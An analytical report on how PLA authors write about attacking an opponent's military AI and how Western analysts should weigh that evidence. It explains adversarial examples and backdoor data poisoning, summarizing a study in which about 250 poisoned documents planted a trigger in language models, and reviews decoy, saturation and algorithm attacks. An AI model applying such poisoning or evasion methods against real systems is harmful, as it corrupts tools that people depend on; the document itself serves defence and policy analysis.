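# Chinese Military Interest in Attacking AI Systems, and How Western Analysts Read It

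## Background: how military AI can be attacked, and how the PLA thinks about war

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort sensor data, recognise targets, steer drones and advise commanders. An opponent can try to make these systems fail by deceiving them, corrupting the data they learn from, or destroying the computers they run on. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission. Its officers and researchers publish a great deal, including on all these forms of attack, mostly in Chinese and for one another. Analysts in the United States, Japan and elsewhere read this work and disagree about what it means.

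One common conclusion is that China is acutely aware of how vulnerable AI systems are. People who repeat it often mean more than that China knows an attacker can make AI fail. They may also mean that China intends to do this to an opponent, or that it is able to. Each claim needs its own evidence. If a PLA officer correctly explains how to fool an image classifier, that is decent evidence that at least the officer is aware. Showing intent requires more, such as a plan, an order, a budget, or a unit assigned to the job. Showing capability requires a tool that works against a system the opponent fields, a way to reach that system, and people who have practised the attack.

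Research, intent and capability do not imply one another. Researchers everywhere publish attacks on AI to help fix the weaknesses, so a working attack need not mean that anyone wants to use it, and a military can badly want a weapon it does not have. Capability is especially hard to judge from outside because the PLA has fought no major war in four decades. *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, a report by Burke, Gunness and colleagues for the American research institute RAND, therefore treats the PLA's ideas about how to fight as the best available guide to how it would fight. Those ideas are a reasonable substitute for evidence from combat, but they are much better evidence of intent than of capability.

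An army can know how to fool an opponent's AI and still trust its own too much. Defense One (2025), an American defence news site, described a PLA that treats an opponent's AI as a target rather than something to fear. In a nearly opposite account, the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2025), a think tank, argued that Beijing depends on AI for command, and that jamming, cyberattack and adversarial inputs could leave Chinese commanders without reliable assessments. Both accounts could be true, since one concerns the opponent's AI and the other China's own. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) found many Chinese defence experts uneasy about fielding AI they could not trust. Their unease shows awareness of China's own weaknesses, but it is weak evidence about China's plans for other countries' AI.

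### How AI fails under attack

Most of the AI discussed here is machine learning. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a model until it gives good answers on a large set of examples, so nobody writes out rules for telling a tank from a truck. If f is the finished model and x is its input, such as an infrared picture of a vehicle, then f(x) is its answer, such as "tank".

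An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In symbols, the attacker looks for a small change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖d‖ measures the size of the change and ε is the size limit. For example, it might bar any pixel from changing in brightness by more than one per cent. Without the limit, the definition would be trivial, because it would include replacing the tank with a cow, which correctly changes the answer.

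Tiny changes to many inputs can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose f computes a weighted sum of its inputs, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and answers "tank" when the total passes some threshold. If an attacker can shift each input by at most ε, shifting every one by ε in whichever direction lowers the total reduces it by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Each shift is too small to notice, but for an image n can be a million. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because it mostly cancels itself out. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they behave enough like weighted sums to have the same weakness.

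The standard reference on such attacks is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It lists well-known cases in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. It includes lidar, infrared and synthetic-aperture radar (which builds pictures from radar echoes) as image data, so the problem extends well beyond ordinary cameras.

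Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a "white-box" attack, he knows everything about the model, including its design and training data. In a "black-box" attack, he knows little or nothing about the model, though he may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. A wartime enemy often can't do even that. He can still build a substitute model, find changes to the inputs that fool it, and try them against the real model, which sometimes works. Much of the gap between knowing about these attacks and being able to carry them out exists because the general method is in textbooks while the opponent's target-recognition software isn't public.

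Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns something wrong. The attacker may want the model to perform badly in general, or to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger. A backdoored recogniser might identify vehicles correctly for years but miss every one that carries a certain marking. To use a backdoor, the attacker needs access to the training data and later a way to put the trigger in front of the deployed system.

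Earlier studies expressed the amount of data an attacker would have to corrupt as a share of the training set, such as 0.1 per cent, which for a large language model is an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), and gave the bigger models proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred tokens (word fragments) of random gibberish.

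The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The backdoored models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The same pattern held when existing models were fine-tuned to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

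This makes poisoning look much more practical than it did, but it does not demonstrate an attack on a command system. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The result matters most for models that learn from the open web, where anyone can post a document. It could matter for a decision support system (software that offers commanders assessments or options) built on a general-purpose language model. An outsider could not poison a recogniser trained on a military's own closed archive of radar images in this way without access to the archive or one of its suppliers.

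Other attacks leave the model alone and falsify what its sensors pick up. With an inflatable tank or a fake navigation signal, the software works as designed on a picture that happens to be untrue. Armies used decoys long before AI, and a good decoy fools people too. (The boundary is blurry. A paint pattern that changes the classifier's answer, while any soldier still sees a truck, is an adversarial example in physical form.)

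An attacker can also target the data centres and power supplies a model depends on, or the links that carry data to it and its answers back. Military writers call physical destruction, such as a missile strike on a data centre, a "hard kill", and use "soft kill" for jamming, deception and data corruption. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity and cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-driven nature of machine learning.

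In Chinese texts too, only a discussion of the statistical attacks shows awareness that AI is fragile in ways older software is not. A proposal to bomb a data centre does not show this, since any computer system can be attacked that way. Even so, this awareness is easy to acquire. The American taxonomy is free to download, and in it Vassilev and colleagues state that the common machine-learning methods have no security proofs of the kind cryptographers often rely on, and that many defences rest only on the observation that they seem to work. It would be odd if Chinese military researchers did not know this. The interesting question is what they and their commanders do with that knowledge.

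### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

Chinese military planners divide modernisation into three overlapping stages, as Stokes (2024) explains in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*. Mechanization means fielding modern platforms and equipment, and informatization means connecting them through networks. Intelligentization means building AI, along with technologies such as big data and quantum computing, into the whole force. The PLA uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for the kind of war that goes with this last stage, with AI used throughout sensing, decisions and weapons.

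Xi Jinping has personally endorsed intelligentization. At the 2017 party congress he told the PLA to finish basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and also to speed up intelligentization. In 2020 the leadership set a goal of advancing all three together by 2027, and at the 2022 congress Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". The defence white papers show the same shift. Iida, in *PLA’s Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, notes that the 2015 paper described war as evolving towards informatization, and the 2019 paper added that intelligentized warfare was "on the horizon". Part of the attraction is the chance to catch up. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly of the Central Military Commission, called intelligentization a rare opportunity to overtake competitors.

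China's top leaders clearly support acquiring AI, but none of these statements concerns attacking anyone else's AI systems.

PLA authors also disagree about what intelligentized warfare is. Iida, who works at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, collected their definitions. One group at the PLA's National Defense University defines it as war supported primarily by AI. Li Minghai, at the same university, defines it much more broadly as war in which intelligent weapons fight across land, sea, air, space, the electromagnetic spectrum, computer networks and human cognition. Some authors see a historical break like the arrival of gunpowder, while others, such as Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the PLA's infantry college, see the highest form of informatized warfare. If intelligentized warfare extends informatized warfare, the PLA can apply its existing thinking about attacking networks to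 attacking AI, but if it is a break, the PLA has to work out new methods.

PLA authors also differ over how much authority to give AI. Yuan Yun and co-authors at the Academy of Military Science would let AI command fast tactical actions such as missile defence and take over part of campaign planning, while humans kept strategic decisions. The more decisions a force delegates to AI, the more an enemy gains by corrupting it, and this applies to the PLA as much as to its opponents.

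Bresnick noted in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare or how AI fits into them, and that the definitions remained purposefully vague. *System Destruction Warfare and the PLA* (Wuthnow, 2026), a briefing updated in June 2026, still gives the name of the PLA's formal strategy as "informationized local wars", where "informationized" is another translation of "informatized". New PLA rules for its military theorists took effect on 1 March 2026 and stress understanding how informatized and intelligentized wars are won, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare*. This emphasis suggests that the PLA is still working out its theory.

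### Why an opponent's AI is a natural target

The PLA's theory of victory is older than its interest in AI. *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018) draws on Chinese military newspapers, journals, textbooks and white papers to trace the theory to the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo War of 1999. American-led coalitions won both wars without annihilating the opposing army, and Yugoslavia lost the second even though its forces remained relatively intact. PLA theorists concluded that modern war is a contest between "operational systems", each combining command, firepower, information operations, reconnaissance and support, and that the side that paralyses the other's system wins. They call this method system destruction warfare.

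The Chinese texts that Engstrom read name four kinds of target, roughly in this order of importance:

- the flow of information, which planners would cut at key data links and network sites so that parts of the enemy force become isolated from one another;
- the system's essential elements, such as command and control, reconnaissance and firepower;
- its architecture, meaning the physical nodes and networks behind those elements;
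- its timing, meaning the cycle of reconnaissance, control, attack and evaluation that Western militaries call the kill chain.

Engstrom's example of timing is an attack that destroys a weapon just before its orders arrive, so the enemy must notice the loss, find a replacement and start the cycle again.

Almost any AI worth fielding in the enemy's system falls under at least one of the four headings. A model that combines sensor reports, for example, depends on the flow of information, is part of reconnaissance or command, and runs on physical nodes. Its main advantage is usually speed, so if its users have to double-check every answer, the enemy loses tempo even though nothing is broken. One Chinese textbook that Engstrom quotes describes what happens when essential elements "fail or make mistakes", which fits a deceived model as well as a wrecked radar.

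However, extending system destruction to AI is an inference. Most of the texts behind Engstrom's account date from the 2000s and early 2010s and were written with command posts and data links in mind. They support the general claim that the PLA intends to attack whatever holds an opponent's force together, but they do not show that anyone planning those attacks knew how a classifier fails. In testimony on Chinese military AI six years after Engstrom's account, Stokes mentions attempts to disrupt an opponent's AI only in passing, as one thing better cyber capabilities would allow.

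The theory is still current. RAND's *Gaining Victory in Systems Warfare* (2023) found that China's whole understanding of the military balance rests on it. *Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), which the US Army's training command (TRADOC) wrote to help American units play a Chinese opponent, puts information networks among the top-priority targets. In 2026, Wuthnow listed system destruction among the PLA's core concepts, alongside a newer one in which AI and big data help to assess an enemy's system and choose which points to hit. He adds that the theory assumes one's own system keeps working. If the PLA needs AI to find an opponent's weak points quickly enough, its way of winning depends on the same technology it hopes will fail for the opponent.

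### How much weight a Chinese text can bear

All of this rests on documents, and they differ enormously in authority. A rough ranking, from most authoritative to least:

| Kind of source | Can outsiders read it? | Main use here |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and defence white papers | Yes | Priorities, with very little on methods |
| Official doctrine, including strategic guidelines and operations regulations | Mostly not | Would come closest to settling intent |
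| Military textbooks | Many of them | What officers learn |
| Signed theory articles in *PLA Daily* | Yes | Ideas under discussion |
| Journal papers | Many of them | What individual experts know and worry about |

The top of the table follows the PLA's own order, as Burke and colleagues describe it: the party leader's military theory, then the Central Military Commission's strategic guidelines, then operational concepts and doctrine.

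The second row is the problem. Engstrom cites a Chinese book of 2009 for the claim that system destruction warfare is a core part of the strategic guidelines, but notes that the guidelines are not public. There is a similar problem with joint doctrine, the rules for how the army, navy, air force and other services fight together. In November 2020 the state news agency Xinhua announced that the Central Military Commission had issued new trial guidelines on joint operations. *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* (Finkelstein, 2021) calls this the first update in 20 years. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, thought the text was unlikely ever to become public. If the PLA has a doctrine for attacking AI, it would be in this sort of document.

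Textbooks are the usual substitute. The best known is the *Science of Military Strategy*, written by active-duty theorists and published in several editions. An article in War on the Rocks calls it the benchmark source on Chinese strategy and notes that Chinese officers study it as a core text. In War on the Rocks' *So You Want to Be a PLA Expert?*, the analyst Peter Mattis treats choosing this book over *Unrestricted Warfare*, a much-quoted work by two PLA colonels, as one of the first signs that an analyst is credible.

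*PLA Daily* is harder to classify. Signed articles on its theory pages are neither orders nor doctrine, though they can sound like policy because the paper is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. The article on counter-AI operations that foreign analysts like to cite is one of these signed articles. Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* warns generally that any one PLA author may not reflect the institution's position or the limits of what its equipment can do. Erickson's *Observations on PLA Studies* passes on similar advice from Mattis, who recommends checking who wrote a text and where they work before deciding how much it matters.

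Journal papers are the least authoritative sources, though in some ways the most candid. Bresnick thinks their authors are unlikely to mislead on purpose, because they write for other Chinese experts. But some authors have no link to the PLA, and those who have one may not know about the latest systems or may lack permission to discuss them. Authors may also censor themselves because open criticism of the PLA can hurt their careers, and the state can remove whole publications. For these reasons, Bresnick makes no claim about how much influence these authors have. Surveys of Chinese military writing, including the one by the Japanese analyst Koichiro Takagi, have the same limits. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the 2026 rules on military theory also cover content and publication procedures. Future publications may therefore not be comparable with earlier ones.

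The more authoritative sources therefore give less technical detail. Xi's speeches carry the most weight but contain nothing about adversarial examples. Engineers' papers can discuss them at length, but those papers aren't binding on anyone.

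## What PLA authors write about attacking an opponent's AI

Foreign analysts often cite a signed article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie, "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare" (关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战), which appeared in *PLA Daily* on 20 May 2025. Counter-AI operations are actions meant to make an opponent's military AI fail or mislead its users. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, also use the phrase "anti-AI warfare", which sounds grander than the Chinese. Kang and Li's title uses *zuozhan*, which means combat or operations, for the counter-AI part, and uses the usual word for war, *zhanzheng*, only in "intelligentized warfare".

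Kang and Li name three targets: the data an AI system takes in, the algorithms that process the data, and the computing power the algorithms run on. The fullest English account of this scheme is in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025), the Defense One article about a PLA that does not fear an opponent's AI. The article summarizes the scheme in one paragraph and leaves out any qualifications Kang and Li may have attached to it.

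### Who wrote it and where it ran

Kang and Li's article ran on page 7, and Defense One places it in a series called "Intelligentized Warfare Panorama". This is probably the column 智能化战争面面观, translated as "Perspectives on Intelligentized Warfare" in the notes to *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, a translation posted on the online forum LessWrong. An earlier article in that column also ran on page 7, in the Military Forum section. The column had run more than 70 instalments by April 2023, so counter-AI operations were one topic among dozens. Most of the newspaper's readers serve in the PLA or the People's Armed Police.

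Morris and colleagues group the article with others from May 2025 about the military use of data. The articles they cite ran on four different pages of the newspaper, so the grouping may be theirs rather than the newspaper's.

Mattis advised readers of Chinese military texts to check who the writers are and where they work. Neither Defense One nor Morris and colleagues say where Kang or Li works. Their article would be decent evidence of planning if they worked in a unit that would carry out such attacks, but weaker evidence if they teach at an academy.

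### Data

Kang and Li describe attacks on data that include feeding the opponent junk data, distorting what its sensors pick up, inserting corrupted examples, and changing how a vehicle appears to radar, heat sensors and cameras. According to Defense One, coatings and emitters would give one vehicle the profile of another and imitate the other vehicle's engine vibration.

False signatures work because a recognition model identifies vehicles only from measurements. If a decoy's measurements match those of a missile launcher, the model labels it a missile launcher, even if it has stood for days on ground where a real launcher is unlikely to be. The attacker doesn't need access to the opponent's computers, because the opponent's own sensors collect the false data.

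Decoys are less likely to work against several kinds of sensor combined. If a decoy has an 80 per cent chance of fooling each of four sensors, and the chances are independent, it fools all four only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). That may be why the list even includes engine vibration, since a decoy that looks right on radar can still be detected if it is cold and silent. But decoys are attractive largely because they are cheap, and imitating each extra signal makes them more expensive.

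Planting corrupted examples in an opponent's training data is data poisoning, so the attacker normally has to reach that data well before the fighting starts. Poisoning is easier if the opponent retrains its image-recognition models during the war on pictures it has just collected. A decoy that a drone photographs this week could then become a training example next month, provided it also fools whoever labels the pictures.

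Defense One recommends that American planners protect the provenance of their data (the record of where each item came from) and look for anomalies. Some PLA authors expect AI to do much of this checking itself. Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng's article *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* ("Understanding the change in ways of knowing in intelligentized war"), published in *PLA Daily*'s Military Forum in November 2026, describes algorithms that rate how reliable and up to date each piece of information is, spot unusual deviations and discard clutter. If an opponent's AI works as they describe, crude junk data won't achieve much. A careful decoy could still get through, because a filter for anomalies passes anything that fits its surroundings.

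### Algorithms

According to Defense One's summary, the attacks on algorithms use "logic tricks and crafted inputs" to exploit a model's weak spots. They confuse the model by breaking its "reward" signals and lead it into fruitless searches.

Crafted inputs are adversarial examples, which exploit the way many tiny changes add up. The remark about rewards is harder to interpret. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for how well each one turned out. Training makes highly rewarded actions more likely. A finished model normally acts without receiving rewards, so an enemy on the battlefield has no reward signal to break. The enemy would have to reach the simulator or face a system that is still learning while it fights.

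AI systems that keep learning while in use are likely to appear in electronic warfare. The South China Morning Post's *‘New form of war’* (2026) describes a Chinese research team that envisions a "self-evolving" network, in which AI learns continuously from its environment and changes how the network communicates. Such a network should be hard to jam by any fixed method. But some of its data would come from the enemy, who could behave the same way for weeks to train it to respond badly. Any network of this kind would have this weakness, including the PLA's own.

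Kang and Li may instead have meant a planning program that scores each option by its predicted result. False sensor data can make a bad option score well, but that attacks the data rather than the program.

False targets can cause fruitless searches by adding options for a planner to consider. A planner that looks six moves ahead, with ten options at each move, has a million possible sequences (10⁶). If false targets add two more options at each move, there are almost three million (12⁶). Good planners skip most sequences, so the real effect would be smaller, but an attacker who can keep adding plausible options can still slow the search.

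Zhang and Meng advise commanders in a fast-changing battle to choose a plan that is good enough and adaptable rather than keep looking for the best possible one. They offer this as a way to cope with tempo and uncertainty, but it would also defend against a trap that relies on the enemy's planner searching for a perfect answer.

An attacker's main problem in using crafted inputs is learning enough about the model. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, notes in *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers control all the data and can see inside the AI. An enemy usually can't do either. A military can also retrain or replace a model without telling anyone, and an attack that worked on the old version may not work on the new one.

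Other PLA commentators suggest methods that need less inside knowledge. According to Defense One, they urge planners to test how an opponent's algorithms make decisions, scramble the signals that guide drone swarms, and manoeuvre in ways that don't fit the patterns the models learned. A model trained on how an air force usually flies should do worse when that air force flies differently. But the unusual route may be a worse one for the attacker, whether or not it confuses the model. Testing the algorithms from outside is also difficult. If a Chinese aircraft approaches a defended area and the radars respond, an observer can't easily tell how much of the response came from software and how much from an officer.

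### Computing power

Kang and Li propose two ways to attack an opponent's computing power. "Hard kill" means physical strikes and cyberattacks on data centres and links. "Soft kill" means flooding the battlespace with electromagnetic noise to tie up scarce computing resources and slow decisions.

Hard kill works best against an opponent whose computing is concentrated in a few places, so the obvious defence is to spread it out. Zhang and Meng describe a force in which individual soldiers, drones, reconnaissance platforms and command centres all do some of the observing and judging. If a strike disables a command post, the others share information and keep a basic cycle going. A target recogniser small enough to run on a drone needs no data centre and keeps working if the drone's link is cut. A decision support system built on a large language model needs much more hardware and is harder to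 spread out. Its data centre may also be deep inside the opponent's home territory, where a missile strike would greatly widen the war.

The soft kill needs some explaining, because noise doesn't use up a computer by itself. It makes real signals harder to pick out, and false signals add contacts that the software has to process. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, contacts arrive at random at an average rate λ, the computer can process them at an average rate μ, and the average delay is

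1 / (μ − λ).

Suppose a computer can process 100 contacts a second. Its average delay is 0.02 seconds at 50 contacts a second and a full second at 99, so roughly doubling the load increases the delay fiftyfold. Above 100, the backlog grows for as long as the flood lasts.

Any system with limited capacity is vulnerable to saturation, with or without AI. Spare capacity helps, and so does a rule for dropping the least important contacts, but that rule starts to drop real contacts if the attacker can make false ones look important. Saturation therefore works better with convincing false signals, and making them requires some knowledge of how the opponent's software ranks contacts.

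### Hitting all three at once

Kang and Li consider hitting all three targets together the most reliable way to "break intelligence", according to Defense One. The summary leaves out their reasons, but a good argument for it is that each target's defences depend on the other two. An army that distrusts its data can cross-check it if it has a sound algorithm and spare computing power. An army whose recogniser keeps making mistakes can retrain it if it has clean data and enough computing power. An army that loses a data centre can fall back on smaller models if they are good enough to cope with the decoys. A simultaneous attack would take away these ways of recovering, and it would also suit system destruction warfare.

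Deception and destruction conflict, because an attacker can deceive a system only while it keeps running and its users keep trusting it. An attacker who spends years planting a backdoor in a model and then bombs the data centre it runs on has destroyed his own work. Heavy jamming can hide the decoys that the opponent was meant to see. It also warns the operators that an attack is under way, which is when they are most likely to start doubting the system.

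A commander would therefore have to decide which systems to blind and which to mislead. He might jam the radars on one stretch of coast and leave the ones facing his decoys alone. This requires good intelligence on what each opposing system does and close coordination between the units that jam, deceive and strike. Defense One reports nothing from Kang and Li on how to make that choice, and without such guidance the idea of attacking "all at once" is incomplete.

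### How much of it is new

Lyle Goldstein, who directs the China initiative at Brown University's Watson Institute, commented on the PLA's idea the day after the article appeared. In South China Morning Post's *How China’s military might use anti-AI tactics on the battlefields* (2025), he called the combination of hard and soft capabilities "particularly interesting" and said the Chinese see war as constantly evolving while keeping various traditional elements. The traditional elements make up a large part of Kang and Li's list:

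| What Kang and Li propose | Older equivalent | Does it depend on machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| False radar, heat and visual signatures | Decoys and camouflage | Partly, if the attacker tunes them to a particular model |
| Corrupted examples | Feeding false reports to an intelligence service | Yes |
| Crafted inputs | Nothing very close | Yes |
| Luring a planner into fruitless searches | Feints | Partly |
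| Strikes on data centres and links | Strikes on command posts and communications | No |
| Saturation with noise and false signals | Jamming | No |

Kang and Li's inclusion of corrupted examples and crafted inputs is the clearest evidence that they know AI fails in ways older software does not. These methods are also the hardest on their list to use against a military opponent. The PLA already has much of what it needs for the older methods, because every large military has jammers, missiles and decoys. Readers who treat the whole list as one new capability will overestimate how much of it is new, and probably how much of the new part is ready.

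The most technical list of methods comes from a 2024 study by PLA researchers, which Defense One describes without naming it. The list includes data pollution (data poisoning), "reversal", backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks. "Reversal" may mean reverse-engineering a model from its answers or swapping the labels on training examples. These are standard topics in the international research literature, so the study is good evidence that PLA researchers know about them but little evidence that they have access to anyone's systems. The study classes all of these methods as soft kill, while Defense One's summary of Kang and Li uses that term for electromagnetic saturation. "Soft kill" against AI in a Chinese text may therefore mean anything from jamming to inserting a backdoor.

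Tong Shouwei and Huang Shuhai, who work at an engineering institute in Chongqing, published *智能化战争的攻防问题与发展动向* ("Offensive and defensive operations and future trends of intelligent warfare") in the journal *National Defense Technology* in 2024. Its abstract is about attack and defence in intelligentized war generally, rather than attacks on AI, and mentions no method for attacking a model. It discusses how attack relates to defence and how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence. Tong and Huang want China to speed up work on intelligent combat forces and on a system for both attack and defence.

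### The same ideas before Kang and Li

Most of these ideas were already in print in 2020. An article in *PLA Daily* of 11 February 2020 urged the PLA to build up advantages in data, computing power and algorithms to speed up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. It described informatized war as having a human in the loop and intelligentized war as having "data in the loop", with control of data as the first thing to fight over. Data, computing power and algorithms are also Kang and Li's three targets. It is a short step from building up these advantages to attacking an opponent's, especially for officers who have studied system destruction warfare.

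Three months later, a writer in *PLA Daily* of 7 May 2020 discussed the risks of military AI. He wrote that algorithms based on big data are still fragile when they meet "toxic data", and that breaking into and sabotaging a potential enemy's systems is normal in war. He presented this as a warning about the reliability of AI in general, and also warned of an arms race and of machines taking over decisions. He did not recommend poisoning anyone's data, at least in that passage. Still, he had described the weakness, and the prospect of enemies exploiting it, five years before Kang and Li.

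A 2021 *PLA Daily* article by Yang Kai and Gao Qinglong discusses how to fight increasingly intelligent drones but barely touches on how their models could fail. Yang and Gao recommend lasers, high-power microwaves and electromagnetic interference, and a mix of soft kill and hard kill. They want weapons that break up swarms, destroy networks and cut links by hitting motherships, platforms and nodes. They also propose using "groups against intelligence", by which they mean massed firepower from strike aircraft, artillery, air defence units and armour.

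Two of Yang and Gao's historical cases are about fooling an opponent's equipment, but neither deception depended on the target using machine learning. In the Bekaa Valley in 1982, Israeli drones tricked Syrian forces into switching on their radars, and missiles that home in on radar signals then destroyed more than ten air defence sites. Yang and Gao also cite Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 stealth drone in 2011, which they attribute to electronic deception. Another case is the killing of the Iranian nuclear physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, which they say involved a machine gun that used AI. They cite it to show how dangerous intelligent weapons are, and don't discuss how to make such a weapon fail.

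Yang and Gao do identify a problem that attacks on AI might help to solve. Drones are cheap, at about $3 million for an American Predator against $123 million for an F-22 fighter, but stopping them takes sensors, interceptors and jammers from across the joint force. Shooting down each drone separately therefore costs the defender more than the attacker. Although Yang and Gao don't make this argument, a pattern that fools one drone could fool thousands if they all carry the same recognition software. The number of drones that the PLA expects to face has made this argument more relevant. Goldstein called the war in Ukraine and the American "hellscape" plan to fill the waters around Taiwan with drones in a war "wake-up calls" for the PLA.

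As far as the summaries show, Kang and Li's contribution was to take a familiar list of what AI needs, match each item with known ways to attack it, and name the result. Such a scheme is easy to teach and to turn into research projects, but it does not mean that the PLA had just discovered that AI is fragile.

### The idea since 2025

Chinese texts from 2026 keep returning to the subject, usually in less detail. In January, Pei Shuai and Shi Haiming (2026), both of the PLA's National Defense University, predicted in *多国动作频频,无人作战力量强势崛起?* ("Many countries are making moves: are unmanned forces on the rise?") that "algorithm confrontation" would become more important. They give the phrase half a line in a list of trends, and the anti-drone weapons they discuss are lasers, microwaves and an American interceptor system that uses AI to find its targets. "Algorithm confrontation" can mean only that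 each side tries to have the faster and more accurate algorithm, without tampering with the other's.

Chinascope's *People’s Daily: AI Revolutionizes Electronic Warfare*, also from that January, summarises an article about using AI to deceive, which the *People's Daily* website republished on New Year's Day. Older electronic warfare systems compare radar signals with a stored library of known threats and may need hours to analyse an unfamiliar one. According to the article, AI can do this in seconds and can generate realistic false targets that mislead radar, communications and guidance systems at the same time. To counter an opponent with such AI, the article recommends rapid frequency changes, quantum encryption, AI-generated decoys, backup links and mobile monitoring stations.

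Nearly all of this, apart from the quantum encryption and the AI-generated decoys, would have made sense to an electronic warfare officer before machine learning. None of the recommendations in the summary depends on how a model learns. The article also praises the move from stored libraries to systems that learn from new signals in real time without mentioning a drawback. An enemy could alter what such a system learns just by transmitting, which he can't do to a stored library, even if it is out of date.

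In July 2026, China Military Online's *浅析电磁空间博弈智能化演进* ("A brief analysis of how the contest in electromagnetic space is becoming intelligent") suggested that AI in the electromagnetic spectrum could decide the outcome of joint operations. The more an opponent relies on AI there, the more valuable an attack on that AI would be, but the article's main claim is that the technology is important.

Explicit references to attacking AI have continued. In April 2026, Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post* that *PLA Daily* had proposed that AI could help develop "anti-AI" strategies to disrupt an opponent's intelligent kill chains. Using AI for this makes sense because finding adversarial examples is a computational task. The proposal was part of a long list of uses for AI that also included detecting cyberattacks, jamming, and screening out disinformation.

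### What publication in *PLA Daily* proves

American authors have published very similar proposals. Two months before Kang and Li, C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025) called for an American doctrine of "AI counter measures". It recommended polluting China's large language models, exploiting the biases of Chinese leaders, and using radio-frequency weapons against the hardware that AI runs on. It also proposed looking for flaws using Conway's Law, the observation that organisations tend to build systems that mirror their own structure. In June 2025, the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on a West Point website, argued that the United States should covertly poison the data of adversaries' AI systems.

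These two pieces prove that some Americans want a data-poisoning programme, but a Chinese analyst could not cite them as proof that one exists. The same caution applies to Kang and Li, although *PLA Daily*'s editors review its contents for agreement with military and party positions, whereas an American opinion page can print views that the government rejects. The Chinese article therefore shows that it is acceptable for PLA authors to recommend attacking an opponent's AI in public, and that editors thought serving officers should read about it. The idea appeared again in April 2026, so it is unlikely that the first article was published by accident.

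Defense One writes that the PLA "assigns work to hit each part" of an opponent's AI, but it bases this on a theory article. Publication shows that editors approved the article, not that the PLA ordered the work. Defense One does describe an exercise at Zhurihe in which decoys fooled AI-assisted targeting, though decoys are the oldest method on the list.

The article may even be a sign that the PLA still has work to do on strategies against AI. Morris and colleagues read it as a call to develop such strategies, and people don't usually call for something their army already has. This is weak evidence, because a theory article probably wouldn't mention a secret programme.

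## Cognitive warfare: attacking the people who rely on AI

Kang and Li want to make an opponent's machines fail, while other PLA authors write about influencing the opponent's people, from generals to voters. They call this cognitive domain operations (认知域作战), meaning actions aimed at what people perceive, believe and decide. "Cognitive warfare" is a looser name for much the same thing.

AI appears in this writing in two ways. An attacker can use AI as a weapon, for example to forge a video of a president surrendering, or feed false data to the opponent's own AI so that its output misleads the commander who trusts it. Only the second is an attack on an AI system, because the forged video would work just as well on a country that had no AI.

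Writers on the subject often blur the two. Defense One, for instance, introduced its article with a line about battles in which AIs distort each other's reality, which could mean either. PLA texts about forged videos and online propaganda are plentiful, so a reader who counts them all as interest in attacking AI will greatly overestimate that interest.

### What PLA authors count as cognition

Zeng Huafeng, a theorist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, gave one of the best-known definitions of cognitive space in a 2017 *PLA Daily* article with Zhu Xueling. They described it as the area where feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs and values exist, and where people reason their way to decisions (reported in Beauchamp-Mustafaga, *Cognitive Domain Operations*, 2019). It includes leadership, morale, cohesion, training, situational awareness and public opinion.

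Most of that list comes from the United States. In *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* ("Characteristics of the cognitive domain operations the PLA envisages"), the Japanese researcher Naganuma (2025) compared Western studies with *PLA Daily* articles. Naganuma found nearly the same items in a 2005 Pentagon document on networked warfare. The Pentagon's list left out public opinion, and the document put a society's values and beliefs in a separate "social domain".

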